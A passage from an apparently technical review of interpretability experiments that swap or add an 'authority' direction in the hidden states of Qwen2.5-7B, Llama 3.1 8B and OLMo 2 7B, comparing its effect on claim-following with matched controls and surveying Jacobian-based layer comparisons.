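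The swap is a stricter test than many steering experiments because it inserts amounts that the model produces naturally. Those experiments add a vector several times its normal length, and an addition that large can change an answer even if the model never uses that direction by itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times the authority vector at one layer raised the share of low-authority prompts on which the model followed the claim from 14% to 76%.

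A swap at one layer had only a small effect, so Shih and colleagues repeated it at eight layers in the same run. They add the changes from swapping in each direction and report the total as a percentage of the original gap between the two conditions. If the model follows the claim in 90% of high-authority prompts and 10% of low-authority ones, and the swaps change these figures to 60% and 40%, the result is (30 + 30) / 80 = 75%. Swaps that completely reversed the two rates would score 200%, so the average change in one direction is half the reported percentage of the gap.

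For comparison, they swapped components along other directions. A random direction is a weak control, because hidden states vary very little along most directions, and swapping two nearly equal numbers changes almost nothing. A covariance-matched control instead uses the difference between two real hidden states, with any part along the authority direction removed, so it points where the states do vary. Another control mixes the main directions of variation at random, giving more weight to those with larger singular values. The table gives the reported shares for the authority direction and the shares that the published ratios and index values imply for the strongest controls:

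| Direction swapped | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 68% | 56% | 30% |
| Random | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Strongest covariance-matched control | 10% | 19% | 14% |
| Strongest control weighted by singular values | 10% | 47% | close to 30% |

The authority direction clearly matters in Qwen, but the paper gives two different figures for how its effect compares with that of the best covariance-matched control. The summary table gives a ratio of 18. The appendix gives scores of 0.35 for the authority direction and 0.049 for the control, on a scale where a complete swap scores 1, which is a ratio of about 7.

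The evidence is much weaker for the other two models, Llama and OLMo. In Llama, one matched control had more than four-fifths of the authority direction's effect, and in OLMo the difference between the authority direction and the controls was marginal. Both results conflict with the abstract's statement that matched controls reproduce almost none of the shift. If random directions had been the only control, the evidence would have looked equally convincing for all three models.

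Swapping more directions had larger effects, but the effects were no more specific to authority. In Qwen, Shih and colleagues added up to three further directions based on the difference between high- and low-authority prompts with false claims. On facts not used to find the directions, an average swap reproduced 33% of the gap with one direction, 69% with two and 84% with four. They then built sets of directions from shuffled authority labels. With two directions, all 99 shuffled sets did at least as well as the real one, and with four, 66 of the 99 did. The same problem could affect tests of whole subspaces, such as the 50 modes in each of Kayal and Dashti's operators, because a swap in a large enough subspace will change the model's behaviour even if the subspace is unrelated to the task.

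### Directions that carry information without causing behaviour

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the authority direction works for other kinds of question. They wrote similar prompts about what objects are made of, and compared directions learned on colours with directions learned on materials, both in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Direction learned on | Gap closed on colour questions | Gap closed on material questions |
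|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 9% |
| Materials | 21% | 57% |

The 74% figure differs from the earlier 68% because it comes from a separate analysis. In both tests, the direction learned on the same kind of question worked far better. On material questions, the strongest of eight covariance-matched controls closed 4% of the gap, and the colour direction did only slightly better.

The amounts carried over from colour prompts to material prompts better than the directions did. When the researchers kept the material direction but inserted amounts measured on colour prompts, they closed 68% of the gap. Inserting the average amount worked about as well, so the model seems to need only a general signal of high or low authority. However, that signal has to be along the direction used for that kind of question.

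For prompts about states and countries, a direction learned on one kind of fact separated high from low authority on the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Yet swapping components along that direction changed the rate at which the model followed the claim by at most 4 percentage points, compared with natural gaps of 45 and 49 points. The researchers changed only one layer at a time, so the contrast with the colour experiment is partly due to method. The result still shows that a direction can separate two conditions almost perfectly even when changing it at a single layer has hardly any effect.

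A reliable difference between conditions shows that the network carries information about them, but showing that later layers use that information requires an intervention with matched controls. This applies to every result that sorts or classifies hidden states, including the grouping of the 57 subjects.

### How few matched comparisons exist

Very few studies seem to use Jacobians or Koopman operators across layers to compare a task with a matched control. None of the studies discussed here fits separate operators to two matched conditions, finds a difference between them, and then confirms by intervention that the difference affects the answer. Fernando and Guitchounts treated 1,000 Wikipedia passages as a single condition. The experiments with Spanish passages included matched conditions and interventions, but used one averaged Jacobian for all tasks. The comparison of recurrent networks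 trained on parts of a combined task followed the dynamics over time rather than across layers, and compared different networks.

Other methods called "spectral" do not fill the gap. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) compares four ways of prompting Phi-3.5-mini on 95 logic problems by measuring how well connected a graph is. Connectivity rose for ordinary prompts (60.0% accuracy) and for prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning (69.5%). It fell for the other two strategies, which were less accurate. With only four conditions, this association could easily be a coincidence, and the strategies also differ in wording. The paper calls the result preliminary.

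*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) comes closer to a Jacobian comparison with controls and interventions. It studies how six language models choose between singular and plural verbs. In "the keys to the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearer noun "cabinet" may mislead the model. The prompts independently vary whether each noun is singular or plural, which makes it possible to distinguish a direction that follows the subject from one that follows the nearest noun.

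For each prompt, the paper takes the derivative, with respect to a hidden state, of the score difference between the two verb forms. Nearly all of these derivatives lay along one shared direction. The next direction had between 1/531 and 1/40 of the shared direction's energy in every model except GPT-2 Large, where the calculation starts from a state that determines the scores linearly. The paper then tests the shared direction by keeping only the part of the hidden state that lies along it, or by removing that part. It also checks how much agreement between models remains after removing the labels or shuffling the prompts.

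This design has matched prompts, interventions and null models, but it takes the derivative of one difference in scores with respect to one hidden state. The derivative identifies the direction in that hidden state that matters for the answer. It does not show how the earlier layers produced that direction, or whether they act differently on singular and plural subjects.
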